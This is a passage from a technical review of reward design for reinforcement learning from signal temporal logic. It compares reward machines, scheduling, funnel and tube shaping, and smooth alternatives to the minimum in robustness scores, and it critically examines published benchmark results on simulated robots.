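Dividing each time unit into ten would increase the taxi's 256 clock combinations to about 20,000. Roy and colleagues instead treat clock values as equivalent when they satisfy the same conditions, and let the agent choose waits very close to whole numbers, where the highest returns tend to lie. This often gave higher returns than whole-number time on tasks that call for long waits. Because the machine's rules are known, they can also calculate the reward that each observed move would have earned with other clock values and waits,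 and train on those results too. This consistently raised the returns.

### Deriving the machine from the formula

People write these timed machines by hand. Deriving one from an STL formula would be more convenient, but *TGPO* and *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* both treat the lack of a compact automaton as a drawback of STL compared with LTL. One difficulty is that a formula such as "whenever the robot leaves the region, it returns within 1 time unit" can start a new deadline at any moment, before earlier ones have run out.

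In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (August 2026), Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai solve this with a one-clock alternating timed automaton, which can split into copies that each have their own clock value. They call the resulting reward machine STL-RM.

Their example concerns the region between positions 3 and 5. The robot must eventually reach the region and, from then on, return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves:

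eventually always ( if outside, then eventually[0,1] inside )

The automaton has five states, which they call locations.

| Location | Meaning | Accepting |
|---|---|---|
| l₀ | the rule about returning does not apply yet | no |
| l₁ | the rule applies from now on | yes |
| l₂ | the robot has left, and the clock is running | no |
| l₃ | the robot returned in time (permanent) | yes |
| l₄ | the robot returned too late or not at all (permanent) | no |

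A run satisfies the formula if the automaton can keep visiting accepting locations forever. From l₀, the automaton can either stay or move to l₁, and moving reflects a guess that the robot can follow the rule from then on. The agent makes this choice as an extra action alongside its movement.

Other moves create an obligation. If the robot is outside the region while the automaton is in l₁, one copy stays in l₁ to detect later departures and another starts in l₂ with its clock at zero. Both copies must succeed.

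To get a single reward from many copies, Bozkurt and colleagues spread a probability mass of 1 over them. An "and" divides the mass equally between its branches. At each step the reward is r times the mass in accepting locations, where r is a small constant. They also soften the predicates, as if noise affected the measured position. In the example, the probability of being inside the region is

0.5 + z, limited to the range from 0 to 1, where z = 1 − |x − 4|

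At the edge of the region the margin z is 0, so the probability is 0.5.

The first two steps of their example, with r = 0.1, go as follows.

1. The robot is at 1.4. The agent chooses to commit to the rule, which moves all the mass from l₀ to l₁ regardless of the robot's position. The reward is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.
2. The robot is at 3.1, just inside the region. The margin is 0.1, so the probability of being inside is 0.6, and this share of the mass stays in l₁. The other 0.4 counts as outside and splits equally. Of this, 0.2 goes back to l₁ and 0.2 goes to l₂ in a new copy with its clock at zero. Now l₁ holds 0.8, and the reward is 0.08.

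The robot then moves to 5.0 and on to 3.8. By the fourth step the second copy's clock has reached 1.2, and the 0.1 of mass still in l₂ moves permanently to l₄. The robot was never outside the region after the first step, but it loses a tenth of the mass because it passed close to the edge. This gives the agent a reason to keep wider margins.

The equal split can also make the penalty for some violations very small. With sharp predicates, the mass in l₁ halves at every step the robot is outside. After ten such steps, less than a thousandth is left in l₁ for all later deadlines. Missing one of those deadlines violates the formula but hardly reduces the reward.

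Under the formal guarantee, a policy with an expected return of exactly 1, the maximum, satisfies the specification with probability 1. For this calculation, future rewards are multiplied by 1 − r after each step in accepting locations, so the return reaches 1 only if the agent receives the full reward of r at every step. A robot that leaves the region and comes back in time satisfies the formula, but its return is below 1 because some of the mass was in l₂ while it was away, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

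Memory is another limit, because new deadlines can keep adding copies to the list without limit, each with its own clock value. Bozkurt and colleagues cap the list at 50 entries in their experiments. When it is full, the mass of any new copy counts as failed.

### How STL-RM performed

The STL-RM experiments used five simulated environments: the cart-pole and four robot arms or hands called Reacher, Pusher, Fetch and Adroit. In each one, the specification applied to a single number x, a rescaled horizontal position. The "partial" task was to reach x > 3 and then x < −3 while staying between −6 and 6. In the "full" task, the agent also had to be back between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after being in either target region.

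Every agent trained with PPO for 400,000 steps, with five random seeds for each method. The comparison agents had general-purpose forms of memory. Some received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x, and the longest window covered a whole 500-step episode. Another used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which learns what to carry over from one step to the next. At each step, the reward for these agents was the robustness of the run so far.

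On the partial task, STL-RM quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and outperformed the comparison agents, except in Fetch, where they were competitive. On the full task, the comparison agents did much worse than on the partial one, while STL-RM satisfied the specification on all or nearly all test runs. In Fetch, STL-RM did better on the full task than on the partial one, perhaps because the extra requirement gave it a more useful learning signal. A version with sharp predicates satisfied the specifications about as often as the one with softened predicates, but usually by smaller margins.

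The agent with 500 past values had all the information it needed about x, so missing information can't explain why it did worse. It may have struggled to find the relevant facts among so many inputs. Its reward was also different from STL-RM's, and the experiments don't include an agent that combines STL-RM's memory with a robustness reward, or 500 past values with STL-RM's reward. They show that STL-RM works better, but not how much of the gain comes from its memory.

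Bozkurt and colleagues used general-purpose baselines because they knew of no reinforcement learning method for STL that supports arbitrarily nested operators. Methods for simpler formulas might have been stronger baselines on the partial task. The experiments also used a single discount factor of 0.99, whereas the theory uses different discounts for accepting and other locations.

### Fixing the schedule in advance

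An agent needs less memory if its schedule is fixed before it starts. For example, "eventually[0,160] A and eventually[0,160] B" doesn't specify the order or the exact times. *TGPO* fixes both, for instance by scheduling A at step 35 and B at step 120. The agent then needs to track only the schedule, the current time, how many goals it has completed, whether it has begun a required stay in a region, and which constraints it has broken.

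During training the system tries many schedules, favouring those that the critic predicts will have a high return. At run time it picks the most promising one. Across five simulated environments, *TGPO* reports an average improvement of 31.6 percent in success rate over the best baseline. It doesn't handle "or" or requirements of the form "always eventually", so it could not perform STL-RM's full task without changes.

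Some methods add nothing to the state except the time. An early one comes from Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*. They take the part of the formula without temporal operators, such as x ≥ 3, and compute its robustness ρ(s) in the current state s. The reward at time t is

ρ(s) + b(t) − ρ_max

where ρ_max is the highest robustness that any state can have and b(t) is a positive bound that shrinks exponentially. The reward is positive when the robustness is above ρ_max − b(t). At the start, this floor is as low as the lowest possible robustness. It then rises, and reaches zero at the start of an "always" interval or at a chosen moment within an "eventually" interval. An agent whose reward stays positive therefore meets the requirement, and it can check this from the current state and time alone.

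The method is called the funnel after the shape of b(t) over time. It works only for STL formulas that apply "always", "eventually" or "eventually always" to conditions on single states, and for combinations of these formulas with "and". Saxena and colleagues support the method with experiments but give no formal guarantee.

Jagabathula and colleagues, in work from September 2026, place the bounds on the state itself instead of its robustness. A spatiotemporal tube specifies a region for each moment in time, chosen so that any run that stays inside the tube throughout satisfies the formula. If the region at time t is a ball with centre c(t) and radius R(t), the reward is

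k ( R(t) − ‖x − c(t)‖ )

where x is the state, ‖x − c(t)‖ is its distance from the centre, and k is a positive constant. The reward is highest at the centre, falls to zero at the edge and is negative outside. As with the funnel, the agent observes only the state and the time.

This covers all of STL in principle, but only because the formula is interpreted earlier, when someone constructs the tube. Constructing the tube took between 0.91 seconds and about a minute for the three test tasks, while training took 15 minutes to an hour.

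The construction also fixes choices that the formula leaves open. In one task, a spacecraft has to pass through either of two separate regions on its way to the goal, but a ball-shaped or box-shaped tube can lead through only one of them. A spacecraft that went through the other region could satisfy the formula and still get negative rewards. Staying inside the tube is thus sufficient for satisfying the specification, but not necessary. The definition of a tube also ignores what the robot can do, so a robot with weak motors might be unable to stay inside one.

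The tests simulated a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and the spacecraft. The results include example trajectories that carry out the tasks, but no satisfaction rates over repeated runs. The cart-pole briefly left its tube between 10 and 12 seconds and then recovered. Jagabathula and colleagues see this ability to recover as an advantage over controllers whose equations break down at the edge of the tube, but they acknowledge that even a short excursion could cause a collision in a safety-critical setting.

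The cart-pole used a box-shaped tube, for which the reward is the weighted sum of the margins in each dimension:

Σ kᵢ min( xᵢ − lᵢ(t), uᵢ(t) − xᵢ )

Here lᵢ(t) and uᵢ(t) are the lower and upper limits in dimension i. Jagabathula and colleagues describe this reward as penalizing any state outside the tube, but a sum doesn't guarantee that. With equal weights, margins of 2 in one dimension and −1 in another give a reward of 1, even though the state is outside the tube.

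### Keeping scores in registers

Past scores can also serve as memory. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a quantitative version of LTL for finite runs, which gives each formula a value between 0 and 1 and has no time limits. It turns a formula into a monitor with registers, which are variables that hold running minimums and maximums. For "eventually p", a register holds the highest value of p so far, and the agent receives that value as its reward at every step. The number of monitor states grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. SPECTRL's task monitor, covered in a later section, also uses registers.

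Adalat and Belardinelli present a proof that the agent can choose its actions from the environment's state and the monitor's state alone. But as they define the monitor, its state changes the same way whatever the agent does. Only the registers record what happened, and the agent doesn't observe them. With "A, then B", a robot in the middle of the line again couldn't tell whether it had been to A. Adding the registers to the agent's observations would solve this.

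They compared three rewards in 12 simulated environments: the quantitative monitor, a Boolean monitor that gives a reward only for full satisfaction, and a handwritten reward. The measure was the average percentage of the task completed over all training episodes, which favours agents that learn quickly. Some of the results were:

| Environment | Handwritten | Boolean | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|
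| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments, all except Frozen Lake. It beat the handwritten reward in only three, including Frozen Lake, where the margin was just a tenth of a point. The largest gap between the two monitors was in Acrobot, but the quantitative specification there included an extra reward for upward speed that the Boolean one lacked, so the gap can't be attributed to the type of monitor alone.

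When a task has several formulas, the monitor takes a weighted sum of their values, with weights chosen by hand. If the agent violates a safety formula, however, it loses the rewards from all the other formulas and receives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the episode.

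## What goes wrong when one score carries many requirements?

One way to fit several requirements into a single reward is to choose weights by hand. The standard STL semantics need no weights, because "and" takes the smallest margin, but the resulting score leaves out the margins of all the other requirements, and real tasks can have very many. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 200 rules for autonomous driving. Even two or three requirements are enough to cause trouble, which comes from four sources.

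### Masking

Suppose a robot has to keep clear of a wall and stay upright, with margins of 0.2 for clearance and 0.8 for balance on a common scale. The run scores 0.2, the smaller of the two. If the balance margin drops to 0.4, the score is still 0.2. An agent rewarded with this score gets the same reward whether its balance improves or worsens, unless the balance margin falls below 0.2.

This mainly does harm when the lowest margin is stuck, either because it has a ceiling, like the cart's position in the cart-pole example, or because the agent hasn't yet learned how to raise it. If the agent could raise the wall margin above 0.4, balance would become the minimum and the agent would start to work on it.

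For a simulated hopping robot at the first time step, Singh and Saha give a margin of −0.44 for forward progress and two safety margins of 0.52 and 0.90. The minimum is −0.44, and it would stay the same even if the first safety margin fell from 0.52 to −0.43, which would make a safe state unsafe.

Later in training, the masking can reverse. Singh and Saha note that a moving robot's progress margin keeps growing while its safety margins stay within a fixed range, so the minimum is usually a safety margin. From then on, moving faster does not increase the robot's reward.

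Masking also happens across time, because "always" is a minimum over steps. If a car's clearance drops to 0.1 metres at step 20, the score for an "always" requirement on clearance can't be above 0.1 for that run, however well the car drives afterwards.

Adding the margins avoids masking because every improvement raises the total. But the total can also rise while one requirement gets worse. For example, margins of 0.2 and 0.8 add up to 1, while −0.2 and 1.5 add up to 1.3, even though the negative margin means the robot has hit the wall. Singh and Saha object to plain sums because a large margin for progress can outweigh a poor one for safety.

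### Mismatched units

A minimum only makes sense if its inputs are comparable. If a car is 0.5 metres from a wall and 20 km/h below the speed limit, the smaller number is 0.5, so the score reflects the clearance. If the designer writes the clearance in centimetres, it becomes 50, and the smaller number is now the speed margin of 20. The car's position and speed haven't changed, but the agent now earns reward for slowing down and none for steering away from the wall.

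Engineers who test control systems call this the scale problem. In falsification, they search for inputs that make a system violate its specification, usually by pushing the robustness score below zero. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) gives the example of a car whose speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At each moment the score is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3000 rpm, 4000 − rpm is 1000, so changes in speed don't affect the score. If the speed is 60, the score gives the search no information about speed until the engine is within 40 rpm of the threshold.

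Mixed units also make a score hard to read. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) considers the formula "always[0,10] speed < 50, or eventually[0,30] rpm > 2700". Suppose speed peaks at 5 and the engine at 1000 rpm. The margins are 45 and −1700, and the score for "or" is the larger one, 45. Next to numbers in the thousands, 45 looks like a near failure, although a speed of 5 is far below the limit of 50. The paper's remedy is to track the range of possible values for the deciding margin. Speed runs from 0 to 120, so its margin runs from −70 to 50, and 45 is close to the maximum.

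A designer of rewards can likewise divide each margin by its range, but has to choose the range. If the car's distance sensor reaches 10 metres and its speed can vary by 100 km/h, the margins of 0.5 metres and 20 km/h become 0.05 and 0.2, and clearance determines the score. If the sensor reaches only 2 metres, the clearance margin becomes 0.25 and speed determines the score. Rescaling doesn't prevent masking either. The robot's margins of 0.2 and 0.8 were already on a common scale, and Berducci and colleagues warn that a dominant requirement can hide the others even after proper normalisation.

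### Conflicting requirements

Some requirements can't all be met at once. In one task that Berducci and colleagues use, a car has to drive a lap of a walled track. The task has seven requirements: avoid the walls, finish the lap in limited time, stay near the centre, keep above a minimum speed, keep below a maximum speed, steer gently, and change the controls smoothly. A car that obeys both the minimum speed and the steering limit will hit the wall if a bend is too sharp.

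If a designer joins all seven requirements with "and", no run on such a track can score above zero, so the best the agent can do is find the least negative score. Suppose the car can get round the bend by exceeding the steering limit, with a margin of −0.2 on that requirement and positive margins on the rest. Or it can obey the limit and clip the wall, with a margin of −0.1. The first run scores −0.2 and the second −0.1, so the agent learns to hit the wall. The formula doesn't rank a collision as worse than an uncomfortable turn. A weighted sum can express that preference, but it trades one requirement against another at a fixed rate, so a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a collision.

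The cart-pole task in the same study deliberately makes its requirements conflict. An obstacle hangs above the track between the cart and its target, and an upright pole would hit it. To pass underneath, the agent has to let the pole tip, which violates the requirement to keep it balanced.

Berducci and colleagues sort requirements into three classes to resolve conflicts. Safety requirements must never be violated, the single target requirement states what the agent has to achieve, and comfort requirements matter only as far as the other two allow. Avoiding a wall therefore takes priority over staying within a steering limit. But comfort requirements also conflict with each other, and the classes don't determine which of them should take priority. The researchers trained driving agents on the ranked reward with and without the comfort requirements, and measured the share of time each requirement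 held.

| Comfort requirement in the driving task | Trained without comfort | Trained with comfort |
|---|---|---|
| near the centre of the track | 33% | 39% |
| above minimum speed | 89% | 48% |
| below maximum speed | 36% | 99% |
| gentle steering | 8% | 27% |
| smooth controls | 32% | 70% |

Four of the five improved, but the trade-off was that the car drove below the minimum speed about half the time. Even the agents trained to steer gently steered gently only about a quarter of the time.

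### A high average with frequent failures

Singh and Saha state their objective as maximising expected robustness, which can favour an unreliable policy. A policy that scores 5 in half its runs and fails with −1 in the rest averages 2, so it ranks above a policy that always scores 0.1 and never fails.

How researchers report results can widen this gap. For example, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* counts negative scores as zero when averaging, so that very bad runs don't dominate. The unreliable policy would then score 2.5, even better than before. The paper also gives satisfaction rates, which readers need alongside the averages.

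Capping the scores from above is a better correction. If every margin over 0.1 counts as 0.1, the unreliable policy averages −0.45 and the reliable one 0.1. But the size of a violation still affects the average. With the same cap, a policy that fails in half its runs by 0.01 averages 0.045, and one that fails in a tenth of its runs by 5 averages −0.41. The agent then prefers the policy that fails five times as often. That may be right if a large violation does much more damage than a small one, but it doesn't maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. A reward of 1 for each run that satisfies the formula and 0 for each that doesn't would maximise that probability, but this reward is sparse.

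Averages are even more misleading when there are several requirements. A policy might have margins of 5 and −1 on two requirements in half its runs, and −1 and 5 in the other half. Each margin averages 2 and their sum averages 4, yet every run violates one requirement. Taking the minimum within each run before averaging gives −1, which exposes the failure. The minimum therefore has an advantage over sums here, despite masking.

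### Six rewards on eight tasks

Berducci and colleagues ran the broadest test described so far of how well different rewards work when a task has many requirements. They used eight simulated tasks, each with five to seven requirements. Besides the cart-pole with an obstacle and the driving task, these include landing a spacecraft next to an obstacle, walking on two legs over flat ground, walking on two legs over rough ground with holes ("hardcore"), and following another car at a comfortable distance. In the other two, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid with 17 controlled joints has to walk to a goal.

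The researchers compared six rewards:

- the hand-written reward that experts had designed for each environment
- TLTL, which gives the robustness of all the requirements joined by "and" at the end of the episode
- BHNR, which scores a sliding window of steps
- a sum in which every requirement has a weight of 1
- a sum with weights of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort
- their own ranked reward, HPRS (hierarchical potential-based reward shaping), in which safety limits the credit for the target, and both limit the credit for comfort.

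For each task and reward, ten agents trained from different random seeds. All rewards got the same number of training steps on a given task. Both legged robots in the last rows of the table below learned with PPO, and the others learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), another method that trains an actor and a critic together. Each trained agent then ran for 50 test episodes, giving 500 episodes per task for each reward.

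In each cell, the first number is the percentage of episodes without a safety violation, and the second is the percentage that were safe and reached the target.

| Task (training steps) | Hand-written | TLTL | BHNR | Equal weights | Decreasing weights | Ranked (HPRS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (1 million) | 87 / 78 | 31 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 94 / 90 | 88 / 78 | 92 / 87 |
| Lunar lander (1.5 million) | 98 / 72 | 92 / 0 | 51 / 49 | 91 / 91 | 94 / 91 | 91 / 91 |
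| Walker, flat (2 million) | 99 / 99 | 96 / 45 | 21 / 0 | 40 / 40 | 43 / 43 | 96 / 96 |
| Walker, hardcore (3 million) | 84 / 29 | 98 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 7 / 3 | 6 / 3 | 85 / 85 |
| Driving a lap (1 million) | 74 / 74 | 38 / 32 | 0 / 0 | 99 / 69 | 96 / 75 | 97 / 73 |
| Following a car (1 million) | 97 / 97 | 94 / 12 | 31 / 0 | 74 / 73 | 82 / 81 | 100 / 99 |
| Ant (130 million) | 96 / 96 | 97 / 0 | 43 / 0 | 85 / 73 | 94 / 7 | 90 / 90 |
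| Humanoid (260 million) | 99 / 99 | 99 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 88 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 99 / 74 |

TLTL agents mostly stayed safe but usually failed to reach the target. They avoided violations in at least 92 percent of episodes on six of the eight tasks, but they never reached the target on five tasks, and their best success rate on any task was 45 percent. BHNR agents were usually unsafe and reached the target only on the lunar lander.

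The sum with equal weights was as good as any other reward on the cart-pole and the lander. The sum with decreasing weights matched it on the lander but reached only 78 percent on the cart-pole, against 90 with equal weights. Both did badly on some of the harder tasks, succeeding in about 40 percent of episodes on the flat walker, 3 percent on the hardcore walker and none on the humanoid. Results were also sensitive to the weights. On the ant, replacing equal weights with decreasing ones cut success from 73 to 7 percent but raised the share of safe episodes from 85 to 94 percent. Decreasing weights also don't amount to a ranking. On the ant, for example, the four comfort requirements have a weight of 0.25 each, so together they weigh twice as much as the target.

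The ranked reward was the only one of the five alternatives that worked on every task. It roughly matched the hand-written rewards, with each doing better on four of the eight tasks. On average, the ranked reward led to safe arrival in 86.9 percent of episodes and the hand-written rewards in 80.5 percent, but that lead comes entirely from the hardcore walker. Without that task, the averages are 87.1 and 87.9 percent. On the humanoid, the hand-written reward was ahead by 25 percentage points. Matching expert-designed rewards is still useful because HPRS builds its reward automatically from a list of requirements.

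*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) had already published the figures for five of these tasks. The 2025 version added the cart-pole, the ant and the humanoid, which extended the test to much harder robots and produced the ranked reward's clearest defeat.

### How far to trust the comparison

Berducci and colleagues designed HPRS, one of the six rewards, and their measure of success ranks the requirements in the same order as HPRS does. For their learning curves, each episode scores 1 if it was safe, plus 0.5 if it reached the target and up to 0.25 for comfort. A car that stays parked gets at least 1, and a car that hits the wall just before the finish gets at most 0.25. No agent was trained on this measure, but a reward built on the same priorities has an advantage under it. The percentages in the table depend less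 on the ranking because they only count episodes. They also don't clearly favour HPRS over TLTL, whose cautious agents get full credit for safety.

Berducci and colleagues' claim that HPRS comes within 5 percent of the best reward on every task is true only on a third measure, which weights each successful episode by how well it met the comfort requirements. On that measure, HPRS gets 28 percent for the humanoid and the hand-written reward gets 23 percent, the reverse of their order in the table. The hand-written rewards came with the environments, so it's no surprise that they do worse on comfort limits that the researchers added.

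Other choices put HPRS at a disadvantage. Berducci and colleagues tuned SAC's settings on the original hand-written rewards, and for PPO they used settings that others had already tuned for the two robots. The settings were not tuned for the older methods, which the team reimplemented. They tried to stay close to the originals but acknowledge that full reproducibility is difficult, and they have published their code and training logs. The table of results gives no spread across the ten seeds, so differences of a few points mean little, and a figure such as 74 percent could come from ten fairly good agents or from seven excellent ones and three that failed.

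The TLTL formula may also have set a harder task than the test measured. Comfort doesn't affect the test's success count, but the formula joins the task's requirements with "and". If these include comfort requirements in the form "always", the conflict built into the cart-pole task makes the whole formula impossible to satisfy. The ant must keep a minimum speed, so if it starts from rest, it violates the formula at the first step. Its score can't rise above that violation for the rest of the run, so improvements in margins that are already higher would not show.

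Berducci and colleagues blame masking for the failure of both logic-based rewards. This is doubtful for BHNR, because their version doesn't use the plain minimum and maximum. It is plausible for TLTL, but there is another possible explanation. When a lander is safe but far from its pad, the target requirement should have the lowest margin, so moving closer should raise the score. But TLTL gives its reward only once, at the end of an episode of up to 600 steps, and SAC has to work out which steps raised it. Li and colleagues got good results from TLTL with an algorithm that weights whole runs and doesn't need to assign credit step by step. The comparison can't separate masking from delayed reward, because it includes neither an agent that receives the minimum at every step nor one that receives a weighted sum only at the end.

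## Does replacing minimum and maximum help?

The most direct way to fix masking is to replace the minimum with a formula that every margin can affect. Only "and" needs a new rule, because "always" applies the same rule over time steps, and the rules for "or" and "eventually" follow by changing signs. Singh and Saha compared the minimum with four replacements, including one of their own.

### Four other rules for "and"

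In the formulas below, ρ₁ to ρₙ are the margins that "and" has to combine. Log-sum-exp, which Aksaray and colleagues used as an approximation of the maximum, has a version for the minimum:

−(1/β) log( exp(−βρ₁) + … + exp(−βρₙ) )

This version errs downwards, by at most (log n)/β, where β is the sharpness.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use two kinds of average, a combination known as AGM:

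- if every margin is positive, ( (1 + ρ₁)(1 + ρ₂) … (1 + ρₙ) )^(1/n) − 1
- otherwise, the sum of the negative margins divided by n.

They first rescale every signal to the range from −1 to 1.

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, take a weighted average in which the lowest margin, m, has the most weight. This is the softmax form. Let dᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m, which measures how far each margin is from the lowest, in units of the lowest. The score is

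- Σ ρᵢ exp(−νdᵢ) / Σ exp(−νdᵢ) if m is positive
- Σ m exp(dᵢ) exp(νdᵢ) / Σ exp(νdᵢ) if m is negative
- 0 if m is 0.

The constant ν plays the same part as β.

Singh and Saha start from the fact that the minimum of two numbers is half of their sum minus their difference. Their rule, "smoothened summation subtraction" or SSS, is

( ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ erf(μδ) ) / n

where δ is the gap between the highest and lowest margins. The error function erf rises from 0 towards 1, so the rule subtracts almost nothing when the margins are close together and almost the whole gap when they are far apart. To remove the kinks in δ, they replace it with (1/η) log Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(η(ρᵢ − ρⱼ)), which is very accurate for their choice of η = 300.

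The robot in the previous section had a clearance margin of 0.2 and a balance margin that fell from 0.8 to 0.4. These are its scores under each rule:

| Rule | Margins 0.2 and 0.8 | Margins 0.2 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| log-sum-exp, β = 10 | 0.1998 | 0.187 |
| log-sum-exp, β = 1 | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| AGM | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| softmax, ν = 3 | 0.2001 | 0.2095 |
| SSS, μ = 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

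The AGM and SSS scores both drop clearly when balance gets worse. The log-sum-exp score barely drops with β = 10, and with β = 1 it is negative for a run that satisfies both requirements. The softmax score rises when balance gets worse. With clearance fixed at 0.2, it peaks at 0.219 when the balance margin is about 0.285, then falls back towards 0.2 as the margin grows. Varnai and Dimarogonas knew that their rule was not monotone. They consider it useful that small improvements earn more than very large ones, because the margins then tend to rise together.

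### No rule has every property

| Rule | Smooth | Sound | Between lowest and highest margin | Free of masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimum | no | yes | yes | no |
| log-sum-exp | yes | no | no | only if β is small |
| AGM | no | yes | yes | only while all margins are positive |
| softmax | except where the lowest margins tie | yes | yes | only for margins near the lowest |
| SSS | yes | no | yes | only while margins are fairly close |

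Some of these entries differ from Singh and Saha's own table. They list log-sum-exp as staying between the lowest and highest margins, but the score of −0.24 is outside that range. They also list AGM as not staying within the range, although both of its averages do.

The entries on masking also need care because shadow-lifting is a weak test. Varnai and Dimarogonas define it as the property that, when all margins are equal, raising any one of them raises the score. Log-sum-exp has this property at any sharpness β, because each of n equal margins affects the score with weight 1/n. But Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* that when the margins differ and β is large, the weight of every margin except the lowest is close to zero. AGM also has the property, but once a requirement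 fails, the score no longer depends on the margins of the satisfied ones. For example, with a clearance margin of −0.2, the score is −0.1 whether the balance margin is 0.4 or 0.8.

AGM also jumps. With a balance margin of 0.8, the score goes from just below 0 to 0.34 as clearance passes zero. Log-sum-exp has no jumps, but it can give a violating run a positive score and a satisfying run a negative one. The first error happens because it overestimates the maximum. If a signal misses its target by 0.1 at both of two steps, "eventually" scores 0.59 with β = 1, although the run violates the formula. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) presents a smooth score that is positive only for satisfying runs, though some satisfying runs still get a negative score.

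Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no score for "and" can be sound, smooth everywhere and idempotent, which means that combining equal margins returns the same number. If one margin is positive and the other crosses zero, a sound score must change sign, so a continuous score must be 0 at the crossing. Starting from the point where both margins are 0, raising either one alone therefore leaves the score at 0. If the score is smooth, raising both by a tiny amount then has no first-order effect, but idempotence requires the score to rise by exactly that amount.

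A designer therefore has to give up one of the three properties, but it need not be soundness. Uzun and colleagues built a score from generalised means that is smooth and always has the same sign as the minimum, though a small constant in the formula makes it slightly non-idempotent. They used it to plan paths for a quadrotor and a landing rocket, where an optimiser follows the score's gradient directly. They did not test it as a reward for a learning agent.

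Another loss is associativity. In ordinary logic, "a and (b and c)" means the same as "a and b and c". But AGM gives margins of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 a score of 0.57 if it combines all three at once, and 0.47 if it combines the last two first. Brackets therefore change how much each requirement counts, and two engineers who group the same requirements differently will train their agents on different rewards. Varnai and Dimarogonas showed that an idempotent rule with shadow-lifting can't be associative. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) used the proof assistant Rocq to check properties of the softmax form and several other logics. They filled in missing parts of the shadow-lifting proof and confirmed that the softmax form approaches the minimum as ν grows. None of the logics they studied had every property they wanted.

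### Does a reward need to be sound?

Singh and Saha gave up soundness, arguing that a reward only has to lead the agent towards good behaviour. A specification may be too strict for any run to satisfy, yet an agent may still behave well by trying to satisfy it. With a looser specification, the agent could learn the same behaviour and get positive scores instead of negative ones. They conclude that the sign of the score doesn't matter, but that a smooth reward makes learning more stable.

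They are right that the sign doesn't affect which policy is best if all episodes have the same length, because subtracting 10 from every step's reward then lowers every policy's total by the same amount. But a sound score also ranks every run that satisfies the formula above every run that violates it, and SSS can reverse that order. For example, SSS gives 0.20 to a run in which the robot hits the wall, with a clearance margin of −0.2 and a balance margin of 1.5. It gives only 0.10 to a run that satisfies both requirements with margins of 0.1 and 0.1.

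The subtracted term limits this trade when "and" has exactly two inputs. SSS then equals the lowest margin plus

(δ/2)(1 − erf(μδ))

With μ = 0.3, this bonus peaks at 0.40, when the gap is about 1.8, and shrinks towards zero as the gap widens. A violation worse than 0.40 therefore cannot get a positive score, however large the margin on the other requirement.

With three or more inputs there is no such limit, because several large margins together can outweigh one violation. Margins of −1, 4 and 4 score 0.72, while a run that satisfies all three requirements by 0.5 scores only 0.5. Singh and Saha prove what they call aggregate soundness: the score is positive if all margins are positive, and negative if their sum is negative. An agent could gain from a violation when some margins are negative but their sum is positive, a case where the theorem gives only a negative lower bound on the score.

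SSS can also score waiting near a goal higher than reaching it, because it treats "eventually" as an average over time steps plus a correction. In the earlier example with the formula "eventually x ≥ 3", SSS gives −0.1 to the robot that waits at 2.9 and −2.4 to the one that reaches 3.1 on the last step, the same reversal that summing the margins caused.

A smooth reward formula is also less useful than it may seem, because SAC, the algorithm that Singh and Saha use, learns from sampled rewards and doesn't need the formula's derivative. The minimum has kinks but no jumps, so a small change in the run causes only a small change in the reward. AGM does have jumps, which are a more serious obstacle than kinks.

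### An early test with two regions

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested the minimum, AGM and the softmax form in 2020 on a simulated robot moving in a plane. The robot started midway between two circular regions and had to keep visiting both. From any moment in the first 6 seconds, it had to reach each region within the next 4 seconds. The learning algorithm tried random variations of a controller and shifted towards those with the lowest cost, which combined energy use with a penalty for negative robustness. In some runs, a feedback controller also guided the robot towards the regions on a schedule.

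The task had two natural solutions, but the robot was too slow for one of them. The table shows what percentage of the 25 runs found the feasible one.

| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| softmax | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Successful runs with the softmax form satisfied the task 20 to 25 percent faster than those with the minimum. But without guidance, runs with the minimum found the feasible solution more often, in 21 cases against 15. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that AGM performed badly because the learning method handles jumps poorly and because AGM gives too much reward for large margins. Their printed formula for AGM also averages the positive margins of a violated "and" instead of the negative ones. This is probably a misprint, but if their program did the same, the comparison was unfair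 to AGM.

### Six simulated robots

Singh and Saha tested the rules on much harder control problems from Gym, a widely used library of simulated tasks. The robots were a running "cheetah", a one-legged hopper, a four-legged ant, a two-legged walker, a three-segment swimmer and a humanoid. For the hopper, the specification was

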